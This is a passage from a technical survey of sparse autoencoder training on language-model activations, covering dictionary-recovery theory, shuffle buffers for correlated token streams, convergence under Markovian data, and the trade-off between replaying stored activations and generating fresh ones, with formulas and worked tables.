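In simulations, about three times as many were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions between features, which their theory leaves out. Once an SAE feature has learned a direction, that direction disappears from the reconstruction error, so training does little to push other features toward it.

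The proof accounts for reuse by tracking what earlier updates have revealed about the random feature directions. A few steps reveal only a small part of them, and the rest still behaves like new random data. This argument works only when the number of steps is small compared with $d$ and $n$, so it does not cover ordinary SAE runs of many thousands of steps.

Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 features on 100 million tokens' worth of activations from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their method matched TopK on reconstruction at equal sparsity and did better than an L1 penalty. Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, they measured agreement between three random seeds instead. Their features agreed more often than TopK's, but less often than L1's in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the top 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about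 33) of features, ranked by activation strength or selectivity, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

### Agreement as a substitute for recovery

Two runs that find the true dictionary must agree with each other, but two runs can also agree on a wrong one, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) treat agreement as a minimum requirement in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, under three conditions. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every activation closely, the atoms that any two activations use must together be close to perpendicular, and the data must contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms.

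A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can provably reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input. Comparing decoder columns would not reveal this difference.

Nelson and colleagues trained their dictionaries in one pass over the data. On synthetic data with 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions, 40 of them active at a time, TopK dictionaries from different seeds had an average matched similarity of only 0.61. The true coefficients could be negative, which TopK does not allow. Allowing negative coefficients, penalizing overlapping atoms and using a five-step encoder raised the similarity to 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the same changes reduced the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.148, but the similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues blame the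 optimization, but real activations may also fit the sparse model less well than the synthetic data did.

### Whether a true dictionary exists

All the recovery theorems assume the linear representation hypothesis, that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most developed defence of this hypothesis in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations have exactly this form and the data contain rich enough combinations of features, the dictionary is unique among efficient ones. No other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per activation, and any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

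An SAE may have far fewer features than the language model. Peng and colleagues show that a dictionary of $m$ features can still recover the most common atoms if its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and it allows the right number of active features. If $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th most common atom is active, the dictionary recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

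The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that do not fit. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$ and $C = 1$, a dictionary of 131,072 features is guaranteed to recover only about 360 atoms. But in simulations, dictionaries recovered many more. The theorem applies to any dictionary with a low enough loss and does not prove that training finds one.

The theory predicts that small SAEs share features with larger ones and that SAEs trained on different data share features common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on 90 million texts with two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs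 trained on different datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but they don't prove that the features are the model's own, because SAEs with the same objective could share the same distortions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that any optimal L1 dictionary must meet, whatever process generated the data. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on less similar text, so their features are at least partly fitted to the dataset.

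**Correlated features.** Many concepts come in hierarchies. Suppose "animal" has direction $a$, "dog" has a perpendicular direction $b$, and every activation is either $a$ or $a + b$. With the true atoms, the code for a dog has two coefficients of 1 and an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with the atoms $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the dog equally well with an L1 norm of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a combined "dog and animal" feature, and the "animal" feature is inactive on dogs. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is, so even perfect training would miss a true dictionary that contains such hierarchies.

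Peng and colleagues reply that the outcome depends on how sparsity is imposed. If the SAE may use a fixed number of features and that number is large enough, activating both "animal" and "dog" adds no penalty. They prove that a sufficiently large dictionary then has features that activate on nearly the right inputs for both parent and child, if the two vary enough in strength. The exact directions can remain ambiguous.

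Their experiments support this reply. As SAEs grew, the feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate, as if it were splitting, and then recovered at the largest sizes. When the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest ones, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

**Concepts with more than one dimension.** If activations lie evenly around a circle, four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. Rotating all four together by any angle works just as well, so no set of directions is the true one. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues excludes this case because opposite atoms violate its condition on overlap. They describe SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches, and their theorem gives conditions under which separate runs find the same patches. But each patch is only part of a concept, and Dorrell shows that very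 wide dictionaries keep dividing such data until every direction in it has its own feature. Separate runs could therefore agree on the patches even if the language model does not represent them as separate concepts.

Recovery also depends on how many features the SAE may activate at once, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. If the limit is too low, the SAE merges atoms to stay within it. Peng and colleagues found a feature in one of their smaller SAEs that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Their largest SAE, which had more features and allowed more of them to be active, represented these separately. Tuning an L1 penalty may not solve the problem. In Plascencia's experiment, the codes were far too dense at all five penalties, and even the best penalty, an intermediate one, recovered almost none of the features.

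Peng and colleagues found in simulations that the number need not be exact. Chen and colleagues avoid choosing a single number by giving groups of features different target frequencies. Their reconstruction error and sparsity changed little once they used at least ten groups and a large enough highest target. This makes the method easier to tune, but it does not show how many features are active in the language model itself.

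## Correlated activations and shuffle buffers

The convergence theorem of Mairal and colleagues requires independent examples from one fixed distribution. A stream of activations can break this requirement by being correlated, so that neighbouring examples resemble each other although the long-run distribution stays the same, or by being nonstationary, so that the distribution changes, for instance because the language model is still training. Text causes correlation even when the corpus and the model are fixed, because the model reads each document from start to finish and a raw stream therefore delivers hundreds of activations on one subject before it moves to the next.

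### How long the resemblance lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a feature's signal remains in the activations after the feature has been active. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the inner product of feature $j$'s decoder direction with the activation at token $t$. The persistence after $\tau$ further tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}$$

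A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as when the feature was active, and 0 means it has returned to its average. In ordinary documents, on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the median persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ and was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. When Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, the exponent was about $-0.9$ and persistence soon reached zero. If these power laws held exactly, about 14% of the signal present one token later would remain after 512 tokens in a real document, compared with less than 0.5% in the mixed text. Most of the long-range resemblance therefore comes from what a document is about rather than from the grammar of single sentences.

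### How a shuffle buffer works

A shuffle buffer breaks up these runs of similar activations. The trainer runs the language model on many documents, pools the activations in memory, and draws minibatches from the pool at random without replacement. When half of the pool has been used, the trainer refills it with activations from new documents and shuffles it again. The optimizer receives each activation only once, so this is still one-pass training. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) instead uses "buffer" to mean a stored set of activations that the trainer replays.

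Refilling the buffer when it is half empty mixes documents that arrived at different times. Half of a document's tokens leave before the next refill, a quarter before the one after that, and so on. Just after a refill, half of the buffer is new, a quarter dates from the previous refill, and an eighth from the one before that.

Published designs differ in buffer size and in how much text they take from each document. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used only the first 128 tokens of each document and refilled the buffer when it was half empty. The paper gives the buffer size as 10,000 tokens, which cannot be right as printed because each minibatch had 16,384. If the figure counts 128-token excerpts instead, the buffer held 1.28 million tokens. Short excerpts let the same number of tokens cover more documents, but the SAE never trains on activations from later in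 a document.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues cut documents at 1,024 tokens, gave each GPU its own buffer and refilled each buffer when it was half empty. Every minibatch combined samples from all the GPUs' buffers, so adding GPUs also improved the mixing. Their description of the buffer does not include its size.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to language models that detect AI-written text. To avoid unstable training, they mixed tokens from different documents in a buffer of one million tokens. They describe the resulting mix as "reasonably uniform". A complete shuffle would have required storing the whole dataset's activations.

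*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a smaller buffer of 163,840 tokens to train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The smaller buffer relies on keeping only 512 random tokens from each text sequence. The trainer refills the buffer before every draw of 8,192 tokens. Random selection covers late positions as well as early ones, but discarding tokens wastes computation. With 2,048-token sequences, for example, three quarters of the activations would go unused.

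### How many tokens of one document reach a minibatch

Suppose every document has $m$ tokens, the buffer holds $N$ tokens and a minibatch has $B$. A full buffer of complete documents then contributes an average of

$$\frac{mB}{N}$$

tokens per document to each minibatch. To see what this does to the gradient, suppose that the contributions of two tokens have correlation $\rho$ if they come from the same document and zero otherwise. If a token shares its minibatch with $c$ others from its own document on average, the minibatch's average gradient is as noisy as one from

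$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + \rho c}$$

independent tokens. The table uses $m = 1{,}024$ and $B = 4{,}096$. Its last column assumes $\rho = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Buffer | Documents in the buffer | Tokens per document in a minibatch | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text read in order | – | 1,024 | 40 |
| 16,384 tokens | 16 | 256 | 154 |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 1,024 | 4 | about 2,900 |

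Without a buffer, the minibatch consists of four complete documents. With the large buffer, it contains tokens from about 98% of the 1,024 documents. After a buffer that refills when half empty has run for a while, $c$ is about a third lower than these figures imply, because the older documents have already lost some of their tokens. Refilling before every draw lowers $c$ further. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* design, each token in a draw of 8,192 appears with about 13 others from the same sequence.

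A million activations from Llama-3.1 8B take about 8 GB of memory, so a buffer of this size is practical. Making it ten times larger would help little in this example, because the equivalent number of independent tokens could rise only from about 2,900 to 4,096.

### What shuffling leaves unchanged

A buffer changes when the optimizer receives each token but does not add any documents. If each document supplies 1,024 tokens, one billion tokens come from fewer than a million documents. With $\rho = 0.1$, they estimate a corpus average about as precisely as 9.7 million independent tokens would, whatever the size of the buffer. Taking 128 tokens from each of eight times as many documents would raise this to 73 million. This would help most with features that occur in only a few documents. For example, a feature specific to one small town might be active thousands of times in a run, all in the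 same few articles.

Shuffling may also do less for the final weights than the table suggests. The earlier estimate of a weight's variance at a constant learning rate, about $\delta\sigma^2/2h$, assumes that the gradient noise is independent between updates. If the noise is correlated over a period much shorter than $1/(\delta h)$ updates, the estimate still holds with $\sigma^2$ replaced by the sum of the noise's covariances over all delays. A buffer moves some of this covariance from within minibatches to between them without changing the sum. With $\delta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $h = 0.1$, $1/(\delta h)$ is about 33,000 updates, while the large buffer in the table holds only 256 minibatches, so the weight would fluctuate about as much with the buffer as without it.

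The Adam optimizer probably benefits more, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. In the table's example, the gradient noise is about 8.6 times as large without a buffer as with the large buffer. Where noise dominates the gradient, Adam without a buffer would move more slowly in any consistent direction by roughly the same factor. A higher learning rate could offset much of this.

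### A convergence theorem for correlated data

Lyu, Needell and Balzano (2019), in *Online Matrix Factorization for Markovian Data and Applications to Network Dictionary Learning*, proved that online dictionary learning can converge without independent examples. They assume that each example is a function of a hidden state,

$$x_t = \varphi(y_t)$$

and that the states $y_t$ form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The examples themselves need not form such a chain. This suits language models, because an activation does not determine the next activation, but a document together with a position in it does determine the next token until the document ends.

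The chain must be able to get from any state to any other, must not be locked into a regular cycle, and must have a stationary distribution $\pi$ that describes how often it visits each state in the long run. It must also mix, meaning that the probabilities for its distant future become nearly the same whatever its current state. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the largest possible distance between $\pi$ and the distribution of the chain after $a$ steps. If the algorithm gives example $t$ a weight of order $t^{-\beta}$, with $3/4 < \beta \le 1$, it is enough that

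$$\Delta(a) = O(a^{-\gamma}) \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 2(1-\beta)$$

For the original weights of $1/t$, any positive $\gamma$ is sufficient. A chain with finitely many states always mixes exponentially fast, which is faster than required.

The other assumptions and the conclusion are essentially those of the original theorem. The dictionary approaches the set of stationary points of the expected cost, which is now an average over $\pi$.

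The original proof requires each new example's expected loss to equal the expected cost $f(D_t)$. This fails in a correlated stream. If the current token comes from a contract, the next one almost certainly does too, so its expected loss is an average over contracts instead of over the whole corpus. The expected increases in the surrogate may then not have a finite sum.

Lyu and colleagues solve this by calculating expectations from what was known $a_t$ steps earlier. By step $t$ the chain has had time to mix, so from that earlier viewpoint the new example is almost a fresh draw from $\pi$. The dictionary has moved only slightly in the meantime, because each step has a length of order $w_t$, the weight of the new example. The proof works if all three of these sums are finite:

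$$\sum_t w_{t-a_t}^2\sqrt{t}, \qquad \sum_t w_t^2\,a_t, \qquad \sum_t w_t\,\Delta(a_t+1)$$

The first sum limits the difference between the empirical and expected losses, the second limits the movement of the dictionary during the waiting period, and the third limits the effect of incomplete mixing. A waiting period of $a_t = \sqrt{t}$ satisfies the conditions and grows from 1,000 steps at step one million to about 32,000 at step one billion. With this waiting period and weights of $1/t$, the terms of the first two sums shrink like $t^{-3/2}$, as fast as the corresponding terms in the proof for independent data.

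### Mixing in a corpus read in order

If a trainer picks each new document at random, the stream no longer depends on its starting document once that document ends. The chain then mixes quickly if document lengths vary. If every document had exactly 1,024 tokens, the position within the document would repeat in a fixed cycle, which would violate the theorem's assumptions. Treating each complete document as one example removes this problem and makes the examples independent.

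Reading the same corpus repeatedly in the same order does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The current token determines which token will appear a million steps later, so the chain never mixes.

A corpus sorted by source can mix in principle but do so too slowly to be useful. Suppose a stream contains legal text and computer code in equal shares and switches from one to the other with probability $q$ after each token. The distance from the stationary distribution after $a$ steps is

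$$\Delta(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q)^a$$

With $q = 0.001$, this is 0.499 after one token, 0.07 after 1,000 and about 0.00002 after 5,000. For estimating the share of legal text, about $1/q$ tokens give as much information as one independent draw, so a run of one billion tokens is equivalent to about a million draws. If the stream switched only once every 100 million tokens on average, the same run would be equivalent to about ten draws.

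The theorem gives both streams the same guarantee because it concerns the limit of infinite training. In a finite run, the second stream would be hard to distinguish from one whose distribution really changes. A million-token shuffle buffer would hardly help, because it would usually contain only one of the two kinds of text.

### The cost of correlation in finite runs

Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this drawback on a small scale. They learned 100 dictionary patches of 10 by 10 pixels from M. C. Escher's print *Cycle*, using 500 minibatches of 1,000 patches. They trained one dictionary on patches drawn independently from the whole picture and another on patches from a random walk that moved one pixel at each step. Both dictionaries could reconstruct the image, but after fewer iterations the random-walk dictionary looked more localized, which they attribute to the walk having explored only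 part of the picture. In 1,000 steps such a walk typically ends up about 32 pixels from where it began, so each minibatch covers a small area. Lyu and colleagues judged the difference between the dictionaries by eye and report no measure of it.

A second experiment used the Ising model, a grid of 200 by 200 magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The simulation flipped at most one magnet per step, and the algorithm learned from patches of snapshots taken at regular intervals. For a fixed length of simulation, taking snapshots more often generally reduced the loss faster, even though the snapshots were more alike. But at the lowest temperature, a snapshot every 10,000 steps worked better than one every 1,000, despite giving a tenth as many updates. Magnets rarely flip at low temperatures, so successive snapshots were almost identical, and Lyu and colleagues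 suggest that the dictionary overfitted to them.

*Cross-Layer TopK* discards tokens during SAE training, but correlated examples are usually worth using once computed, unless they are near-duplicates. Activations from one document share a subject but differ from word to word, so they probably aren't that similar. Discarding some of them makes more sense when updating the SAE takes more compute than running the language model.

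### SAEs that need contiguous text

Some SAEs cannot train on shuffled single tokens because they use the order of the text. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues gives each feature a state that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\big(h_j^{(t-1)} - a_j^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's sparse coefficient at token $t$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states $h_j^{(t)}$. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ is learned and can be at most 0.999. A token's contribution falls to 12% of its initial size after 20 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, while 77% remains after 256 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.999$. Shuffling individual tokens would fill the state with contributions from unrelated documents.

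Luo and colleagues therefore trained on unbroken sequences of 256 tokens, resetting the states to zero at the start of each. A minibatch had about 2,048 tokens, or eight sequences. They still shuffled whole documents, using a buffer of 10,000. Two related designs also need tokens kept together. The Temporal SAE trains on pairs of adjacent tokens, and Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each activation from earlier ones, trains on whole sequences.

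Language models have the same difficulty in training, since they also need text in order. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a buffer that holds thousands of partly read documents. To build a training sequence, the program picks a document at random, reads on from where it last stopped, and moves to another random document if the first one ends before the sequence is full. Parts of a long document therefore end up in sequences produced at different times. SAE trainers could similarly compute activations for complete documents, cut the activations into sequences, and shuffle the sequences.

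End-to-end training also requires contiguous text. It inserts the SAE's reconstructions into the language model and penalizes changes in the model's predictions, which depend on all the earlier tokens in a passage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained on shuffled activations with an ordinary loss and added the end-to-end penalty only for the last 25 million tokens, so most of the training didn't need contiguous text. The reconstructions then did 20–50% less damage to the language model's predictions, about the same improvement as full end-to-end training gave.

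### Measured effects on SAE quality

There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same SAE on the same tokens with different buffer sizes. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the Gemma Scope SAEs significantly, but they did not check this systematically.

In the closest test, Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs on minibatches of either 2 or 32 unshuffled sequences of 1,024 tokens. The differences on SAEBench, a collection of tests of SAE quality, were minor and not significant. This suggests that very poor mixing does little harm for a while. However, the SAEs had already learned their features, the fine-tuning was short, and the two settings also differed in minibatch size and therefore in the number of updates (about 12,200 with 2 sequences and 760 with 32).

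A full training run of the Persistent SAE provides indirect evidence. After about 500 million tokens, it explained 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M, compared with 94% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on shuffled tokens. (BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole minibatch, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.) On Gemma 2 2B, both explained 73%. On Pythia, 96% of the Persistent SAE's features were still alive, compared with 91% for BatchTopK. On Gemma, the figures were 91% and 92%, so minibatches drawn from only eight sequences did not cause widespread feature death.

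The comparison does not isolate the effect of shuffling, because the Persistent SAE also receives information from earlier tokens. Its decoder used 400 to 500 nonzero states per token, compared with about 20 coefficients in the BatchTopK SAE. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs. They also added a weighted copy of the previous token's coefficients to an ordinary SAE on Pythia, which removed at most 0.9% of the reconstruction error. Using coefficients from 32 tokens back removed about 0.2%.

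## Reusing activations instead of generating new ones

Replaying stored activations saves passes through the language model and gives the optimizer more chances to fit them, but it adds no new ones. How well replay can substitute for generating new activations therefore depends on how much of the model's activation distribution a stored set of a given size covers.

### What a stored set covers

If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a stored set of $U$ independent activations contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$. With $p = 10^{-7}$ and 20 million activations, the feature appears twice on average and is missing about 13.5% of the time. If the set contains two examples, 64 passes over it show those same two examples 128 times, while a stream of equal length (1.28 billion fresh activations) would contain about 128 different examples.

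Training on two examples of a feature 64 times each gives the optimizer as many chances to adjust the feature's weights as training once on each of 128 different examples. But each example also contains other features, and averaging over $m$ different examples shrinks that unrelated content to roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its size, which is 71% for two examples and 9% for 128. More passes over the same two examples do not reduce the 71%.

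Real activations cover fewer rare features than the formula suggests, because a rare feature's occurrences cluster within documents. If the feature appears five times in every document that mentions it, 20 million tokens contain only 0.4 such documents on average, and the chance of missing the feature rises to 67%.

### Replay at a fixed training budget

Koriagin and colleagues measured the trade-off between fresh and repeated activations by training 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using web text from FineWeb. They trained one SAE for each combination of four dictionary widths, three training budgets and eight set sizes. Each comparison fixed the number of presentations $P$ and varied the number of unique activations $U$ from $P/128$ to $P$, so an SAE trained on a small set received as many updates as one trained on a fresh stream. The SAEs used BatchTopK with an average of 32 active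 features, and the score was EV on one million held-out tokens.

SAEs trained on very small sets did badly. With 128 million presentations, a 16,000-feature SAE reached an EV of 0.580 on one million activations shown 128 times, compared with 0.639 on fresh ones. Sets much smaller than the budget were enough to close most of this gap. The table gives the smallest tested set that came within 0.005 of the best EV for the same width and budget, with the number of passes in brackets.

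| Features | $P$ = 128 million | $P$ = 640 million | $P$ = 1.28 billion | Best EV at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16) | 20 million (32) | 20 million (64) | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8) | 40 million (16) | 40 million (32) | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 80 million (16) | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 160 million (8) | 0.720 |

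At the largest budget, every width needed about 1,250 unique activations per feature. With 32 features active per token, the average feature is then active on about 40,000 different activations. The required set is only approximately proportional to the width, because each tested set was twice the size of the previous one and the true threshold could be little more than half the listed value. Between 16,000 and 128,000 features, the required set could have grown with any power of the width from about 0.67 to 1.33.

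For the three narrower dictionaries, doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion presentations did not change the required set size. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the stored set need not grow with the budget past this point. At 128 million presentations, the widest SAE reached an EV of only 0.673, so it was too poorly trained to benefit from more data. The small sets in the first column therefore don't show that wide SAEs need little variety.

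Koriagin and colleagues' results show that quality depends a good deal on the number of presentations, although they write in their ICML 2026 abstract that it depends mainly on the number of unique activations. One pass over 128 million activations gave the narrowest SAE an EV of 0.639, while 64 passes over 20 million gave it at least 0.648.

The same pattern appeared in layers 5 and 25 of Llama and in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, although the plateaus ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. These checks used 32,000 features and 1.28 billion presentations. The Qwen runs also used TopK instead of BatchTopK, so they differ from the Llama runs in both model and activation function. In a separate comparison on Llama with 640 million presentations, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU all reached their plateaus at 40 million unique activations. JumpReLU had the highest EV, 0.763, but it used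 about 100 active features per token instead of 32.

With the same width and budget, training on activations from Python code again required 40 million unique activations, but training on those from mathematical text required 80 million. On the mathematical text, EV was 0.652 with 20 million unique activations, 0.661 with 40 million, 0.665 with 80 million and 0.667 without replay. Fresh data was still best in both domains, by a small margin.

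*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) includes a training log in which the gains from further epochs shrink. The SAE had about 16,000 features and processed 24.6 million tokens from a video model in each epoch. Its EV was 0.685 in the first epoch, 0.706 in the second, 0.708 in the third and 0.712 in the tenth. The first figure is low partly because it averages over the beginning of training. All four figures were measured on the training data, so they would not reveal overfitting.

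### A formula for the value of repeats

Koriagin and colleagues summarize their grid with a formula that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. It converts a set of $U$ activations and a number of repeats into an effective count, the number of fresh activations that would be equally useful. Let $R = P/U - 1$ be the number of passes after the first. The formula assumes that the value of a further pass decays exponentially, so that after $r$ repeats it is $e^{-r/R^*}$ times the value of fresh data. Adding up the first pass and all the repeats gives

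$$N_{\text{eff}} = U + U\int_0^R e^{-r/R^*}\,dr = U\Big[1 + R^*\big(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big]$$

When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, the effective count is close to $P$, so repeats are nearly as good as fresh data. When $R$ is much larger, the count levels off at $(1+R^*)\,U$, and further passes add almost nothing.

The effective count then enters a formula for EV, with one penalty for limited width and another for limited data:

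$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$$

Here $D$ is the number of features. The constants reproduce the measured scores if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. Letting $R^*$ depend on the width fitted the 96 runs much better than keeping it constant, with a typical error of 0.0048.

For 16,000 features, $R^*$ is about 24.0. A set of 20 million used for 1.28 billion presentations has $R = 63$, so

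$$N_{\text{eff}} = 20\,\big[1 + 24.0\,(1 - e^{-63/24.0})\big] \approx 466 \text{ million}$$

The width penalty is 0.085 and the data penalty is 0.023, which leaves an EV of 0.651. Other set sizes with the same budget give:

| Unique activations | Passes | Effective count | Predicted EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 1.28 billion | 0.660 |
| 40 million | 32 | 737 million | 0.656 |
| 20 million | 64 | 466 million | 0.651 |
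| 10 million | 128 | 249 million | 0.643 |

The formula predicts a loss from replay of 0.004 with 40 million activations and 0.009 with 20 million, so with a tolerance of 0.005 it recommends 40 million. In the experiment, 20 million was enough. Across the twelve combinations of width and budget, the formula's recommendation matched the measurements in six and was one step too large in the other six.

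The formula also overestimates how much a narrow SAE gains from more data. It predicts that doubling a fresh stream from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations would raise EV by 0.0057 at this width, but the best measured EV rose by only 0.0008. Because the width and data penalties are separate terms, the formula cannot represent a small dictionary that barely improves with more data. For a larger budget of 8 billion presentations, the formula gives an optimal set size of about 93 million activations, but the measured plateau suggests that a much smaller set might be enough.

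It is more reliable inside the tested range. A version fitted to the smallest and largest budgets predicted EV at the middle budget with a typical error of 0.0031. A version fitted to the three narrower dictionaries predicted EV for the widest one well at 1.28 billion presentations, but less well at smaller budgets.

According to the fit, repeated activations lose value faster with wider dictionaries. The average repeat is worth half a fresh activation after about 39 passes with 16,000 features, and after about 14 with 128,000. Language models reach that point sooner, after four to five passes when trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten when trained on 300 (Chai and Xiong, 2026, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*).

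One limitation comes from the form of the equation. More passes can only raise the effective count, so they can never make the predicted score worse. In the experiments of Chai and Xiong, about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, allow for this by counting every repeat as fresh data and then adding an overfitting penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is

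$$\text{constant} \times R \times \frac{\text{parameters}}{U}$$

This fitted their language models and those of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the effective count did. Koriagin and colleagues compared only two versions of the effective count, so their fit cannot show whether many passes ever harm an SAE.

The penalty for repeating data is clearly much smaller for SAEs than for language models. An SAE with 16,000 features on Llama has about 134 million weights, so 63 repeats of 20 million activations give $R \times \text{parameters}/U \approx 420$. Chai and Xiong calculate a ratio defined almost the same way, and it is about 0.6 for a typical language model trained for four epochs, where the penalty is already measurable. Yet the SAE lost at most 0.005 in EV, probably because it must reconstruct 4,096 numbers from every activation, while a language model learns to predict one token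 at a time, so each of the SAE's examples is much harder to memorize.

### What the average score can miss

Koriagin and colleagues report that replay cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64, based on the smallest set within the tolerance. They give each threshold as an interval that extends to the next larger tested set, and at the upper ends of those intervals the factor is 4 to 32. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 also reduces the savings. At 640 million presentations, it doubles the recommended set for three of the four widths and lowers the factor from 8–32 to 4–16.

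Each of the 96 SAE configurations was trained only once, so the differences between neighbouring set sizes include chance variation between runs. That variation is probably small, because the formula's typical error was only 0.0016 in two of the twelve combinations, which would be unlikely if scores varied much more than that from run to run. Chance variation could still move a borderline set across the threshold.

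Rare features are a more serious concern, because average EV barely changes when an SAE fails to learn them. Suppose an SAE misses 10,000 features that are each active on one token in 10 million, and each missing feature leaves another 10% of the activation's variance unexplained on the tokens where it is active. Together the features affect about one token in 1,000, so average EV falls by roughly 0.0001, a fiftieth of the tolerance. The evaluation is also too small to detect such a loss, because a feature this rare has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once among one million held-out tokens.

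*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialized SAEs for particular domains because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly. Replaying a small set of general activations would presumably make that problem worse. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare how well SAEs trained with and without replay represent features of known frequency.

Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of their SAEs through SAEBench, the collection of quality tests used in Karvonen's fine-tuning experiment. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a given concept, hardly depended on the size of the set. Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and predicts from the description where it is active, also changed little. But for SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 features, the interpretability score came close to its best value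 only at 160 million unique activations, while the EV rule had given 40 and 80 million, respectively.

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, as with the "animal" feature that is inactive on dogs. With 32,000 and 64,000 features, absorption, by contrast, got worse as the number of unique activations grew. This may be because a more varied set contains enough examples of specific concepts for the SAE to learn separate features for them, which then absorb parts of the general ones. If so, absorption is low on a small set because the SAE has learned fewer specific features, which is not a reason to prefer replay.

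Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found the same thing in a different experiment (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million activations, and those trained on 25 or 50 million preserved the language model's predictions almost as well.

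Their features were much less alike. When Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. With 50 million activations, 29% did. An SAE trained on a small budget can therefore reconstruct activations well and still learn mostly different features from one trained on a large budget. These runs did not test replay, because each activation was used only once and the smaller runs therefore had fewer presentations too. More passes over the same 5 million activations might have raised the 2%. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure whether SAEs trained on a replayed set learn similar features across random seeds, so the effect of replay on that similarity is unknown.

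Which activations are chosen matters as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons. Farthest-point sampling also favoured unusually long activations. A set built this way might cover more rare features, but it also distorts how often they appear in the SAE's training data.

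### Theory of repeated passes

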